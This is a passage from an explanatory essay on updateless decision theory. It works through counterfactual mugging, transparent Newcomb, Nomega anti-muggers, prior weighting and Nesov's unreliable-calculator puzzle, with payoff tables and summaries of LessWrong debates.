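Nesov's claim holds for the restricted sum. Its two probabilities, 0.41 and 0.09, are in the same proportion as the updated probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18, so they already reflect what the first ball reveals about the urn, and an agent that uses them doesn't need to update. But FAWS is right that this no longer holds if the agent fixes the first colour in the payoffs and then uses the prior probability that the second ball is red, which is 0.5. FAWS also agreed with Nesov that updating away something you control is a mistake, but replied that this didn't make it safe to hold a fact fixed without updating on it.

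### Which facts can an agent update on?

To decide when ordinary updating is safe, FAWS proposed dividing the input X in Dai's algorithm into two parts. X1 is everything that is the same in every instance in which the program S runs, and X2 is the rest. The agent can build X1 into a modified program, S′, by doing a normal Bayesian update on its list of possible worlds. S′ stays updateless about X2. Since S never receives an input without X1, FAWS concluded that S′ should always give the same output as S.

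In the urn game, the rules belong in X1, because you know them whichever ball you draw first. The colour of the first ball belongs in X2, but updating on it is harmless in this game, since what you do after drawing a red ball has no effect in worlds where you drew a blue one. FAWS allowed for such cases, but called updating on part of X2 "obviously more dangerous" and noted that it splits the agent into different versions in different environments. According to another LessWrong comment, an agent with limited computing power that concentrates on what follows from its own observation has more resources for its own part of the problem, but coordinates less well with the versions of itself that observed something else.

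The mugging shows that the definition of X1 needs a qualification. Suppose again that Omega predicts your answer by studying your program without running it. The program then runs only in the tails world, so every input it receives includes Omega's report of tails. Read literally, the definition puts that report in X1 and allows the agent to update on it. The agent then excludes the heads world and refuses to pay. Dai's requirement of logical independence rules out this update, because Omega's payment in the heads world depends on what the program would return.

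If Omega makes its prediction by running your program, a simulated copy of you in the heads world is also asked for money, so being asked no longer shows that the coin landed tails. If you are equally likely to be the real person or the copy, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, even if you update and consider only what your action causes. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs about being a simulation can make causal decision theory compatible with the ex ante optimal policy, the one the agent would have wanted to commit to before finding itself in the problem. All of their methods require the predictor's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy, and they report that in some problems without this property, no reasonable theory of such beliefs always works.

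FAWS also offered a test that doesn't depend on how Omega makes its predictions. An agent may update on a fact if doing so gives the same answers as an updateless analysis that doesn't hold the fact fixed. The report of tails fails this test, because updating on it favours refusing to pay, while the analysis that includes both worlds favours paying. In the urn game, the colour of the first ball passes the test.

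Applying the test takes more work than updating, because the agent also has to carry out the wider analysis. Adding the heads world is enough to test the report of tails, but the agent still assumes that Omega rewards people who pay. Testing that assumption would require an even wider set of worlds.

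## What goes wrong when too few situations are counted?

The narrowest boundary event an agent could use contains only the worlds that match everything it has observed. This event is sure to include the actual world, but in the counterfactual mugging it leaves out the heads world once the agent has seen tails. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 when both worlds count, but it loses $100 when only the tails world does.

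Comparing policies instead of actions doesn't solve the problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent acts as it would have precommitted to act only if it both selects a policy and stops conditioning on its observations. They prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because policy selection alone brings no benefit. An agent that compares "pay if asked" with "refuse if asked" only in the tails world still refuses.

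*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice receives a card that is High or Low, may show it to Bob, and wants him to think it is unlikely to be High. Suppose the two cards are equally likely, Bob reasons well about how Alice plays, and she loses p² dollars, where p is the probability he gives to High. If Alice draws Low, showing the card lowers p to 0 and costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves p at 0.5 and costs her 25 cents. She therefore shows it if she counts only the worlds in which her card is Low.

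But if Alice shows every Low card, Bob can tell that a hidden card is High, and she loses $1 whenever she draws High. Her average loss is 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card. An updateless agent can hide a Low card because it still counts the situation in which it drew High.

### Two transparent boxes

In both of these examples, the observation is equally likely under every policy. Counting too few situations causes a different problem when the policy affects what the agent observes. The entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* on the online reference site Arbital gives the full rules for the puzzle with two transparent boxes. You may take both boxes or only the large one. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise.

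Omega's rule has to refer to what you would do on seeing a full box. Omega couldn't always follow the rule "fill the large box exactly when this person will take only that box". If someone takes both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty, Omega breaks the rule whether or not it fills the box.

Suppose first that Omega predicts perfectly, and that you see that the large box is full. If you count only the situations in which it is full, taking both boxes gives you $1,001,000 and taking only the large one gives you $1,000,000, so you take both. If you also count the situations in which it is empty, taking only the large box is better, because people with that policy find it full and get $1,000,000, while people who would take both find it empty and get $1,000.

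With a perfect predictor, anyone who considers taking both boxes in front of a full one is considering something that can't happen. Arbital avoids this complication by allowing Omega a small chance of error. If Omega is right 99% of the time, and you collect the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty, the expected values are:

| Policy on seeing a full box | Omega is right (99%) | Omega is wrong (1%) | Expected value |
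|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that updates on seeing the full box still prefers to take both boxes, because that gets it $1,000 more. According to Arbital, two rival theories agree on this. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because the choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. It also recommends taking both, because the agent can already see the million and its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there.

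The evidential agent would have done better not to look. It expects $11,000 with transparent boxes but $990,000 with opaque ones, where it takes only the large box because that choice is evidence that the box is full. If someone offered beforehand to cover the boxes, and Omega accounted for this in its prediction, the agent should be willing to pay up to the difference of $979,000. An updateless agent has no such reason to avoid free and accurate information.

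Arbital notes that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. If you count only the situations in which you have already arrived, paying only loses you $1,000, so you wouldn't pay. A driver who foresees this leaves you behind. Intuition alone is a weak guide here, because many people think you should pay the driver but take both boxes, despite the shared structure.

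The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks taking both boxes is rational, even though people who take one end up richer. In a critique of functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which is closely related to updateless decision theory, he called its recommendation to take one box here "insane". The table shows that people who reason as Schwarz does will rarely see a full box. That doesn't prove him wrong, because the table's averages include outcomes with an empty box, and you can see that yours is full.

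### An answer that depends on where zero is

An agent might compute the restricted sum over only the situations in which the large box is full, without updating on the box being full. Suppose again that Omega is a perfect predictor and that utility equals dollars. Taking only the large box makes it certain that the box is full, so this policy scores 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000. Taking both boxes makes a full box impossible, so that policy scores 0 × 1,001,000 = 0. Taking only the large box therefore has the higher restricted sum, and it also scores higher in the full calculation.

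This agreement is a coincidence. When the policy affects the probability of the boundary event, the restricted sum's ranking can change if the same amount is subtracted from every utility. Here, subtracting 2,000,000 reverses it:

| Calculation | Policy | Original utilities | After subtracting 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box only | Take only the large box | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Full box only | Take both boxes | 0 | 0 |
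| Full and empty box | Take only the large box | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Full and empty box | Take both boxes | 1,000 | −1,999,000 |

Leaving a situation out of the sum has the same effect as including it with a utility of 0. On the original scale, 0 is the utility of getting nothing, which is close to the utility of the $1,000 that people with an empty box get. After the subtraction, 0 is the utility of $2,000,000, so leaving out the situation where the box is empty has the same effect as counting it as better than anything the game can pay.

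In general, subtracting c from every utility changes the difference between the restricted sums of two policies π and ρ by

−c × (P(B under π) − P(B under ρ)).

In the mugging, tails has a probability of 0.5 under both policies, so this term is zero. Counting only tails therefore gives the same answer wherever the agent sets the zero point of its utility scale, and that answer is wrong by the updateless standard. With the transparent boxes, the probabilities under the two policies are 1 and 0, so the agent can get either answer by moving the zero point.

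If the agent set zero at the utility of $1,000, the restricted sums would be 999,000 and 0, and the difference between them would be right. But to know that zero belongs there, the agent would have to work out what happens when the box is empty, which the boundary was supposed to let it ignore.

The difficulty arises because the set of possible worlds in which the box is full depends on the policy. In the 99% version of the problem, the fixed worlds are one in which Omega is right and one in which it is wrong. An agent that counted only the world in which Omega is right would compare 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 with 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. It would take only the large box, and moving the zero point wouldn't change that.

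### Two arguments for counting both sides of the coin

The narrow count has no such instability in the mugging, so arguing against it there takes a different argument. In a LessWrong debate about whether to pay Omega, one participant asked what would be wrong with an agent that doesn't care about versions of itself in worlds it knows aren't actual. Another replied with a symmetric version of the mugging.

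In this version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, Omega then gives you $10,000 provided that you would have paid on tails. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000 provided that you would have paid on heads. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
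| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

Whichever way the coin lands, someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing, so the refuser can't object that the payer's gain lies in a world that never happened.

Suppose an agent counts only the situations consistent with what it observes, and treats its responses to heads and tails as independent. When it sees heads, the best complete policy it can find is to pay only on tails, which is worth $10,000 in the heads world, so it refuses to pay. When it sees tails, it decides the best policy is to pay only on heads, and refuses again. Each plan relies on a payment the agent would never make, because by the time it had to pay, it would be counting different situations and would have changed its plan.

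Others questioned whether the example requires the agent to count both worlds. Your responses to heads and tails come from the same way of making decisions, so you might reasonably expect them to match. Then the only realistic options are "always pay" and "always refuse", and always paying leaves you $9,900 better off even if you count only the side of the coin you can see. The reply was that the two versions of you observe different things, so their choices need not match. One participant suggested having Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that paying on heads would no longer imply paying on tails. Someone who always paid would still get $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

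In the side-bet argument, from the same debate, the agent faces the original mugging but can first bet on Omega's coin at even odds. An agent who intends to pay Omega can stake $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, leaving $4,950. If it lands tails, the agent wins $5,050 and pays Omega $100, also leaving $4,950. An agent who intends to refuse and makes no bet gets nothing in either case.

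The refuser can't catch up by betting. If they bet X dollars on heads, they gain X on heads and lose X on tails. If the payer adds the same bet to the $5,050 on tails, they finish with 4,950 + X on heads and 4,950 − X on tails, which is $4,950 ahead of the refuser either way. Whatever even-odds bets the two people make, the payer does better on at least one side, because the payer's results on heads and tails add up to $9,900 and the refuser's add up to $0.

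The objection to this argument is that the mugging allows no bet beforehand, just as it allows no binding commitment. To choose the right stake, you need to know Omega's terms while both outcomes of the coin toss are still possible. The argument therefore shows what someone who knows the game in advance loses by being disposed to refuse. It doesn't give someone who has just learned that the coin landed tails a way to recover the $100.

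### The case for refusing to pay

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post from the same forum, gives a reason to treat the original mugging differently from the symmetric one. In "all-upside" problems, ignoring an observation makes the agent better off in the situation it is in. In "mixed-upside" problems such as the counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in when it decides. The claim that paying has the higher expected value then depends entirely on the agent's prior.

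By this standard, the symmetric mugging is all-upside, because the person who pays ends up richer in the actual world. A theory could therefore recommend paying in the symmetric version and refusing in the original. The distinction between the two kinds of gain provides a principle for caring about counterfactual selves only in cases like the symmetric mugging, although one participant in the debate thought that would be arbitrary. According to the post, it is quite possible to construct theories that get the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones.

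A commenter on the post distinguishes the two problems differently, and argues that the gains go to other possible selves in both, but that in the mugging the self who decides exists whatever it does. The commenter contrasts this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out what the predictor did, and where choosing differently can rule out the world the agent is in. The transparent boxes resemble that case, since a person who would take both boxes will almost never face a full one. In the mugging, Omega reports tails and asks for $100 whether or not you would pay, so the case for refusing is stronger than the case for taking both boxes.

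The two cases also differ in whether you would like to find that you had precommitted. In Newcomb's problem, you would like to find that you had committed to taking one box, and taking one box is a sign that you had. After Omega's coin lands tails, you would rather find that you had not committed to paying, and refusing is a sign of that.

Defenders of paying answer that paying does better on average. In the LessWrong debate, their main opponent called this circular because the average includes the heads world, and the two sides disagree about whether that world should still matter. One defender replied that we think about decision theory before we face such choices, to guide what we do later. At that point, both results of the toss are possible and paying is the better policy. The defender added that judging the policy only by the tails world assumes that one should update, so the charge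 of circularity applies to the opponent too.

A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a stronger argument for the defender's side. Suppose an agent is offered the chance today to become one that will pay in a mugging tomorrow. The coin hasn't landed yet, so accepting maximizes ordinary expected utility. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore won't keep a policy of refusing, and the commenter concluded that theories recommending refusal aren't worth studying.

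The opponent in the other debate accepted this reasoning for future muggings but not for one that is already under way. If you have never thought about the game and the coin has already landed tails, it is too late to change yourself before the flip. He also raised the stakes by supposing that you must now lose a hand, because agreeing to this would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. The defender still thought this a good deal, comparing it to a sacrifice for someone who would have risked as much for you. In both cases, agreeing has the higher expected utility under the prior and refusing has the higher expected utility under the updated probabilities, so calculating expected utility can't settle which probabilities to use.

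### Can an updating agent choose the policy that is best in advance?

In the mugging, an updating agent that suspects it is Omega's simulated copy can still decide to pay. The same suspicion can lead it to the best policy with the transparent boxes, for example if Omega makes its prediction by showing a full box to a simulated copy of the agent, and both the agent and the copy care only about how much money the real agent gets.

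If your policy is to take only the large box, you and the copy will both see a full one. When you see it, you might assign probability 1/2 to being the copy. If you are the copy, taking only the large box leads Omega to fill the real large box, which raises the real person's winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If you are the real person, taking only the large box costs you $1,000. On average, taking only the large box is better by 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000.

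This approach doesn't guarantee the best policy. A policy is stable if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if the parts of the world that depend on the policy vary smoothly with it, a policy is stable exactly when no slight shift towards any action would increase its expected utility as judged in advance. The best policy always meets this condition, but a much worse one can too, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley as well as at a summit.

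One of the paper's examples shows how much stable policies can differ. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with her twin or testify against her. Theodora wakes twice to make this choice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora tends to choose as Dorothea would, but less decisively. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 by the paper's formulas. Never cooperating is also stable and is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is stable too, but it is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available to her.

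The method also requires the agent to suspect that it may be someone whose observations differ from its own. Cooper and colleagues allow this, and they explain why with another pair of twins, who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin looks at her shoes and rules out being the other, her beliefs no longer cover everyone whose choice depends on hers, and causal reasoning can miss the best policy. In the mugging, an agent that has heard Omega report tails would likewise have to give some probability to being part of Omega's prediction in the heads world.

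## What goes wrong when too many situations are counted?

An agent that counts only the tails world refuses to pay Omega, while one that also counts the heads world pays. But a broad prior also includes worlds where Omega never appears, and in some of them another being rewards people who would have refused Omega. An agent that counts these worlds too can end up refusing to pay.

### The anti-mugging

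In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader described a "counterfactual anti-mugging" carried out by No-mega (later also spelled Nomega), who is as trustworthy as Omega. Without asking you anything or offering you a choice, Nomega predicts whether you would have given Omega the $100 if you had met Omega instead. If you would have refused, Nomega gives you $10,000. Otherwise you get nothing.

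Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the result depends on exactly what Nomega predicts. He would get the money if Nomega predicted what he would do knowing about Nomega, but not if it predicted what he would do without knowing. Someone else asked whether the example had a point, and was told that a being that rewards one response could exist just as easily as one that rewards the opposite, so the best commitment depends on which you expect to meet.

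The original comment also gave a version with known odds. You are about to open a magic box with a number p written on it. Nomega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. A later reader calculated that you should commit to paying Omega if p is below 9/29, or about 31%, but assumed that Omega asks for $1,000. With Nesov's figure of $100, the threshold is about 33%.

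In a June 2010 open thread on LessWrong, a commenter reported that Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if he actually met Omega. You might instead meet Nomega, and both beings respond to the intentions you had before meeting either of them. You lose with Nomega if you intended to pay, and with Omega if you intended to refuse. Since nobody tells us in real life which kind of being is more common, the commenter thought that any answer would be a guess. He noticed that the same argument applies to Newcomb's problem, where one can imagine a Nomega that rewards people for taking both boxes.

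A LessWrong post of November 2020 turned this into an argument that updateless decision theory doesn't recommend paying. It gave Omega and Nomega a probability of 0.5 each and compared committing to pay with not committing:

| Situation | Probability | Commit to paying | Don't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
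| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Paying is still better by $2,475 across the two Omega rows. But refusing is better by $5,000 in the Nomega row, so it is better overall by $2,525.

### Why it doesn't help that Nomega is improbable

Suppose Omega has probability o and Nomega has probability n. Committing to pay is worth 4,950 × o, and refusing is worth 10,000 × n. Paying is therefore better only if

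o / n > 10,000 / 4,950 ≈ 2.02.

Omega has to be a little more than twice as probable as Nomega. This threshold stays the same even if the agent thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that either being exists, because shrinking both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. So the agent can't dismiss Nomega as far-fetched unless Omega is clearly less far-fetched. One commenter on the 2020 post added that the less probable a decision problem is to begin with, the more likely it is that something else in the prior outweighs it.

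The threshold also depends on the prize. If Nomega pays $50,000, Omega has to be about ten times as probable as Nomega. Nesov objected that a critic who is free to invent such beings can get any answer to any thought experiment. For example, one Nomega could pay $50,000 to people who do commit to paying Omega, and others could reward people for cooperating or for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

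The 2020 post suggests that its argument might also apply to the symmetric mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and people who always pay finish $9,900 richer either way. It does apply if Omega and Nomega are equally probable and Nomega pays $10,000 to people who would always refuse. Always paying is then worth 0.5 × $9,900 = $4,950, and always refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The agent therefore refuses, giving up a certain gain of $9,900 in its own world because of Nomega, even though it can see that Nomega isn't there.

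An agent that updates would ignore Nomega as soon as it met Omega. An updateless agent counts both the Nomega world and the heads world because its response to Omega affects what happens in each. During the discussion of the anti-mugging, one participant admitted to wrongly assuming that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists.

Demski (2024) gives a more general example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy agrees with a theory that updates. If their reward is larger than what a mugging on Earth offers, an updateless agent refuses the mugging. It refuses even after learning that it lives on Earth, because learning this doesn't reduce the weight of Lizard World in its calculation.

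According to Demski's post, anyone who says that updateless decision theory pays Omega is assuming that the prior contains no lizards or other considerations that would change the choice. Demski calls this "quite a large assumption". Agents need broad priors to learn, but broad priors also give some weight to very strange worlds.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether other theories have the same problem. A conventional agent might avoid apples all its life because it believes a god will reward it for this after death. Demski replied that an updateless agent has this problem as well as the one with the lizards, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. One reason is that a conventional agent could find evidence in its own world about whether the god exists, but such evidence doesn't help with lizards that an updateless agent already knows are elsewhere.

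### Ruling such beings out

The simplest response is to stipulate that Nomega doesn't exist. Nesov defended this in 2020, arguing that no calculation is possible otherwise. People who discuss Newcomb's problem don't consider every being that might punish them for their answer, and he saw no reason to treat the mugging differently.

In the comments on *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, another forum post, one participant compares thought experiments to tests, each designed to check a particular feature of a decision theory. The mugging checks whether a theory gives weight to the side of the coin that didn't come up. If a discussion of it turns to the probability of anti-muggers, the participant thinks someone should change the thought experiment to exclude them. On this view, it wouldn't matter if a broad prior favoured anti-muggers.

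This is a good reason to leave Nomega out of a test, but it doesn't help an agent that has met Omega and has to decide what to do. The participant pointed out that Omega's trustworthiness is supposed to make the agent believe the description of the game, which rules out other situations. The post's author replied that Omega can produce this belief only after the agent has met it. If the agent updates on the meeting, why shouldn't it also update on the coin? If it doesn't update, the best policy is the one favoured by its original prior, which includes Nomega.

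The participants in the 2010 thread had already considered what Omega would have to say to reproduce the thought experiment in real life. Since an updateless agent cares about other possible worlds, not only the actual one, Omega would have to show that Nomega exists in none of them, or in so few that they make no difference. The commenter who had raised the problem took this to mean that Omega must prove that your own prior made Nomega less probable than Omega all along, which he called "a very tall order".

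One could instead exclude Nomega by assuming that powerful predictors only set problems in which your reward depends on what you do in that same problem. The reward Nomega gives you depends on what you would do in Omega's problem. But another LessWrong commenter objected that Omega already imposes highly arbitrary dilemmas on people, so it is hard to see why its arbitrariness should stop there.

An agent's limited computing power might also justify leaving such beings out. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that an agent should focus on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse than Lizard World. If the lizards' computing power is as limited as ours, they probably won't bother to predict what we do. If they have vastly more, we can't work out what they want, so they gain nothing by trying to influence us.

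The argument is weaker against beings with simple rules. Working out Nomega's effect took one row of a table, so the agent can't exclude Nomega on the grounds that considering it takes too much computation. Nomega also doesn't need a motive for influencing anyone. Demski's lizards reward updating because they like it, and they might do so whether or not anyone on Earth has thought about them.

### Expecting them to cancel

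For every being that rewards refusal, one can imagine another that rewards payment. A participant in the 2010 thread called the second kind Yes-mega. If Yes-mega is as probable as Nomega and pays the same prize, their effects cancel, and the expected gain from paying Omega is still $4,950. Critics of Pascal's wager argue similarly that a god who rewards belief is no more likely than one who punishes it.

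The participant tried to show that this works for all such beings at once. Each being does one thing if it predicts that you would pay Omega and another if it predicts that you would refuse, and its opposite swaps the two responses. Every being is also the opposite of its opposite, so they all fall into pairs. If both members of each pair are equally probable, their total effect on the choice is zero.

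If Omega also cancelled out with its opposite, there would be nothing left to decide. The participant argued that Omega's opposite would lie to you, claiming to be Omega and describing Omega's rule but then rewarding people who refuse. We are told that the being in front of us is honest, so the opposite is much less probable than Omega.

Another participant objected that if lying makes a being less probable, then other pairs must also contain one honest being and one liar, and those pairs don't cancel either. The first participant then proposed a different kind of opposite for a world in which all such beings are honest. This opposite also reverses what it says about itself, and truthfully offers to reward people who refuse its own request. But this being doesn't care how you respond to Omega, so it isn't the opposite of one that does. The first participant had also admitted that they couldn't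 prove that small imbalances between pairs wouldn't dominate the calculation, especially when the stakes are high.

Some simple arithmetic shows how closely the two sides have to match. Let y be the probability of Yes-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. The advantage of paying is then

4,950 × o + 10,000 × (y − n).

Paying wins if Nomega's probability, n, exceeds Yes-mega's, y, by less than 0.495 × o, or about half of Omega's probability. This condition is easy to meet if Nomega and Yes-mega are both improbable compared with Omega. But if Nomega is a thousand times as probable as Omega, paying wins only if Yes-mega's probability is no more than about 0.05% below Nomega's.

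Nesov gave a looser version of the argument in 2020, writing that if nobody has specified what these other beings want, their incentives will be "all over the place" and so will almost certainly cancel. This holds if the agent thinks each being is equally likely to reward paying or refusing, because each then adds zero to the difference in expected utility between the two.

The beings' rewards are much less certain to cancel out if the agent gets its prior from a formula that gives each being a definite rule and a definite weight. If there are a million equally probable beings and a coin toss decides which response each one rewards, nearly equal numbers will reward each response, but one response will typically lead by several hundred beings. If Omega is only as probable as each of these beings and they all pay $10,000, Omega contributes about half as much as a single being, so the imbalance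 would almost always determine which response has the higher expected utility.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* likewise pointed out that lizards affect an agent's behaviour only if they outweigh "Anti-Lizard-Worlds" that penalise what the lizards reward. Demski agreed that the post had overstated its case, but doubted that everything cancels out, and still expected that other possible worlds would often influence the agent's actions more than its knowledge of its own world, unless someone designed the prior to prevent this.

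### Preferring simpler worlds

Many people feel that Omega should count for more than Nomega because Omega has actually appeared. An agent that doesn't update can't treat Omega's appearance as evidence that Omega is more common. It can ignore worlds that its response to Omega doesn't affect, just as you can ignore what you would do after a forecast of rain when the forecast is dry. But it can't ignore the Nomega world, because its response to Omega affects what happens there.

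A commenter on the 2020 post argued that the Nomega world has a much lower probability under the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. Each extra bit halves a world's weight, so a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The commenter supposed that Omega and Nomega each take 1,000 bits to describe, which gives each a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But Nomega could base its reward on your behaviour in any world. Describing a Nomega that has picked the world containing Omega takes another 1,000 bits to specify that world, which reduces this Nomega's weight to 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Your response to Omega affects only this kind of Nomega, and Omega outweighs it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

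The 2020 post's author replied that Nomega needn't simulate a world with Omega in it, just as you can often predict a program's output without running it. The commenter answered that the objection holds if Nomega reasons about the Omega world in any way. A description of Nomega has to refer to Omega, so it will be longer than a description of Omega alone. Even if it is only 100 bits longer, Nomega's weight is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

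The argument works with far less than that. If Nomega takes one more bit to describe than Omega, Omega is twice as probable, just short of the break-even ratio of 2.02. With two more bits, Omega is four times as probable, which is enough. Contrary to another objection, this reasoning doesn't let an agent ignore the heads world after seeing tails, because heads and tails take equally long to describe and so have equal prior weights. The argument compares only prior weights and doesn't involve updating.

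Larger prizes can undo this advantage, because a short description can specify an enormous amount of money. Suppose Nomega takes 100 more bits to describe than Omega, and specifying a prize of $10⁴⁰ takes another 20. Nomega with this prize then has a weight lower than Omega's by a factor of 2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Multiplying this factor by $4,950 gives about $6.6 × 10³⁹, which is less than the prize, so refusing has higher expected utility. This requires utility to keep growing with money, as in the cases where the whole sum does not exist, so such prizes affect an agent with bounded utility less.

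A rival can also be described without mentioning Omega. A being that rewards everyone who refuses to pay for benefits in worlds that aren't actual would also reward refusing to pay Omega. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski notes that the lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, so a description of them needn't single out Earth. If utility is bounded, spreading the reward over many worlds would leave less of it at stake on Earth. But the lizards could give the entire reward only to those who refuse muggings in every other world, so a single payment on Earth would forfeit all of it.

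In a reply to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a commenter argued that in reality you would pay, because a broad prior makes muggers more probable than anti-muggers. The post's author answered that other probabilities matter too. The author thought we don't know nearly enough to say which policy the theory implies under a given prior, and saw this as a reason to doubt that the theory is useful.

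### Keeping Omega in the calculation

Nesov expected unspecified beings like Nomega to cancel, so he decided that ruling them out wasn't strictly necessary after all. He thought the hardest part was including Omega without discarding it as just another Nomega. Before the agent takes the description of the game into account, a being that asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads is one of countless beings with every kind of rule, and the agent has no reason to single it out.

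This is a problem for anyone who relies on cancellation. On heads, Omega pays $10,000 to people who would pay when asked, while Nomega pays $10,000 to people who wouldn't. If the agent assumes that every reward for paying has an equally probable counterpart for refusing, Omega's reward cancels too. That leaves only the $100 the agent would hand over on tails, so it refuses. To get the usual answer, the agent has to treat Omega's offer as known but ignore how the coin landed, as Nesov proposed.

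## Can two reasonable boundaries give different answers to one problem?

Most readers of the counterfactual mugging draw the boundary in the same place without discussing it. On 31 January 2011, Nesov posted "Counterfactual Calculation", a thought experiment about an unreliable calculator, and readers drew the boundary in different places and got different answers. The puzzle led him to introduce the term "boundary event" four days later.

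A test asks you whether Q is even. Q is a complicated formula that works out to a natural number, but you can't compute it yourself, and you have no reason beforehand to think that even is more likely than odd. You type the formula into an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "even", so you write "even" on your test sheet.

Omega then appears and asks you to consider all the possible worlds in which you typed the same formula on the same occasion, but the calculator displayed "odd". You decide what final answer Omega writes on the test sheets in those worlds, regardless of what the version of you there does. Should you choose "even", given that you are 99% sure that Q is even?

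One commenter found this easy and said Omega should write "even", because Q is probably even and a calculator that displays "odd" is therefore probably wrong. Q is the same number in every world, so it seems natural to use whatever you have learned about it in all of them.

### The calculation with "even" as given

Nesov's updateless analysis uses the probabilities from before you looked at the display. Q is then equally likely to be even or odd, and the calculator is right 99% of the time either way. If a correct sheet is worth 100 and an incorrect one 0, the two possible instructions compare as follows. You write "even" on your own sheet in both cases.

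| Q | Display | Prior probability | You dictate "even" | You dictate "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 | 100 | 100 |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 | 100 | 0 |
| Odd | "even" | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected value | | | 50 | 99 |

Dictating "odd" is far better. If Q is even, dictating "even" corrects the sheets in the 1% of worlds where the calculator made an error. If Q is odd, dictating "even" spoils the sheets in the 99% of worlds where the calculator was right. The two cases are equally likely under the prior, so dictating "even" instead of "odd" changes the share of worlds with correct sheets by an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 99 = −49 percentage points.

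This result depends on what Omega does in the worlds where the display shows "odd". When a participant asked, Nesov agreed that Omega needs to know only what you would say if you saw "even", not that you actually saw it and gave an instruction. Omega therefore carries out your policy for "even" in every "odd" world, much as in the mugging it decides whether to pay on heads by what you would do on tails. If Q is odd, only 1% of worlds contain a version of you that saw "even", but what that version would say determines the sheets in the other 99%.

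### The calculation with a random visit

FAWS describes a different version of Omega's visit, in which Omega picks one possible world at random and appears there, whatever the display shows. Your policy might then be to have Omega copy the result you see onto the sheets in the other worlds, or to leave those sheets as they are.

Suppose Q is odd. Omega has a 99% chance of visiting a world where the calculator displays "odd", and copying that result makes every sheet correct. It has a 1% chance of visiting one where the calculator displays "even", and copying that makes every sheet wrong. The expected value of copying is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. The calculation is the same if Q is even, so copying is worth 99 overall. Leaving the other sheets alone has the same expected value, because 99% of them are correct whatever Q is.

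FAWS compared this to a game with an urn that holds 99 white balls and one black ball. You like white balls, and you may draw a ball at random and have all the others changed to its colour. If you decline, you have 99 white balls. If you draw, you have a 99% chance of getting 100 white balls and a 1% chance of getting none, for an average of 99 again. To make the game closer to the puzzle, FAWS added a secret coin toss that determines which colour you get points for, and 99 of the balls always have that colour.

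The averages are equal, but someone might still prefer the policy with less risk. One commenter would rather accept wrong answers on 1% of the sheets than run a 1% risk that every sheet is wrong, and would therefore tell Omega to write "odd". Nesov gives the same answer, but Nesov's calculation makes it better by 49 points without any aversion to risk.

### What Nesov and FAWS disagreed about

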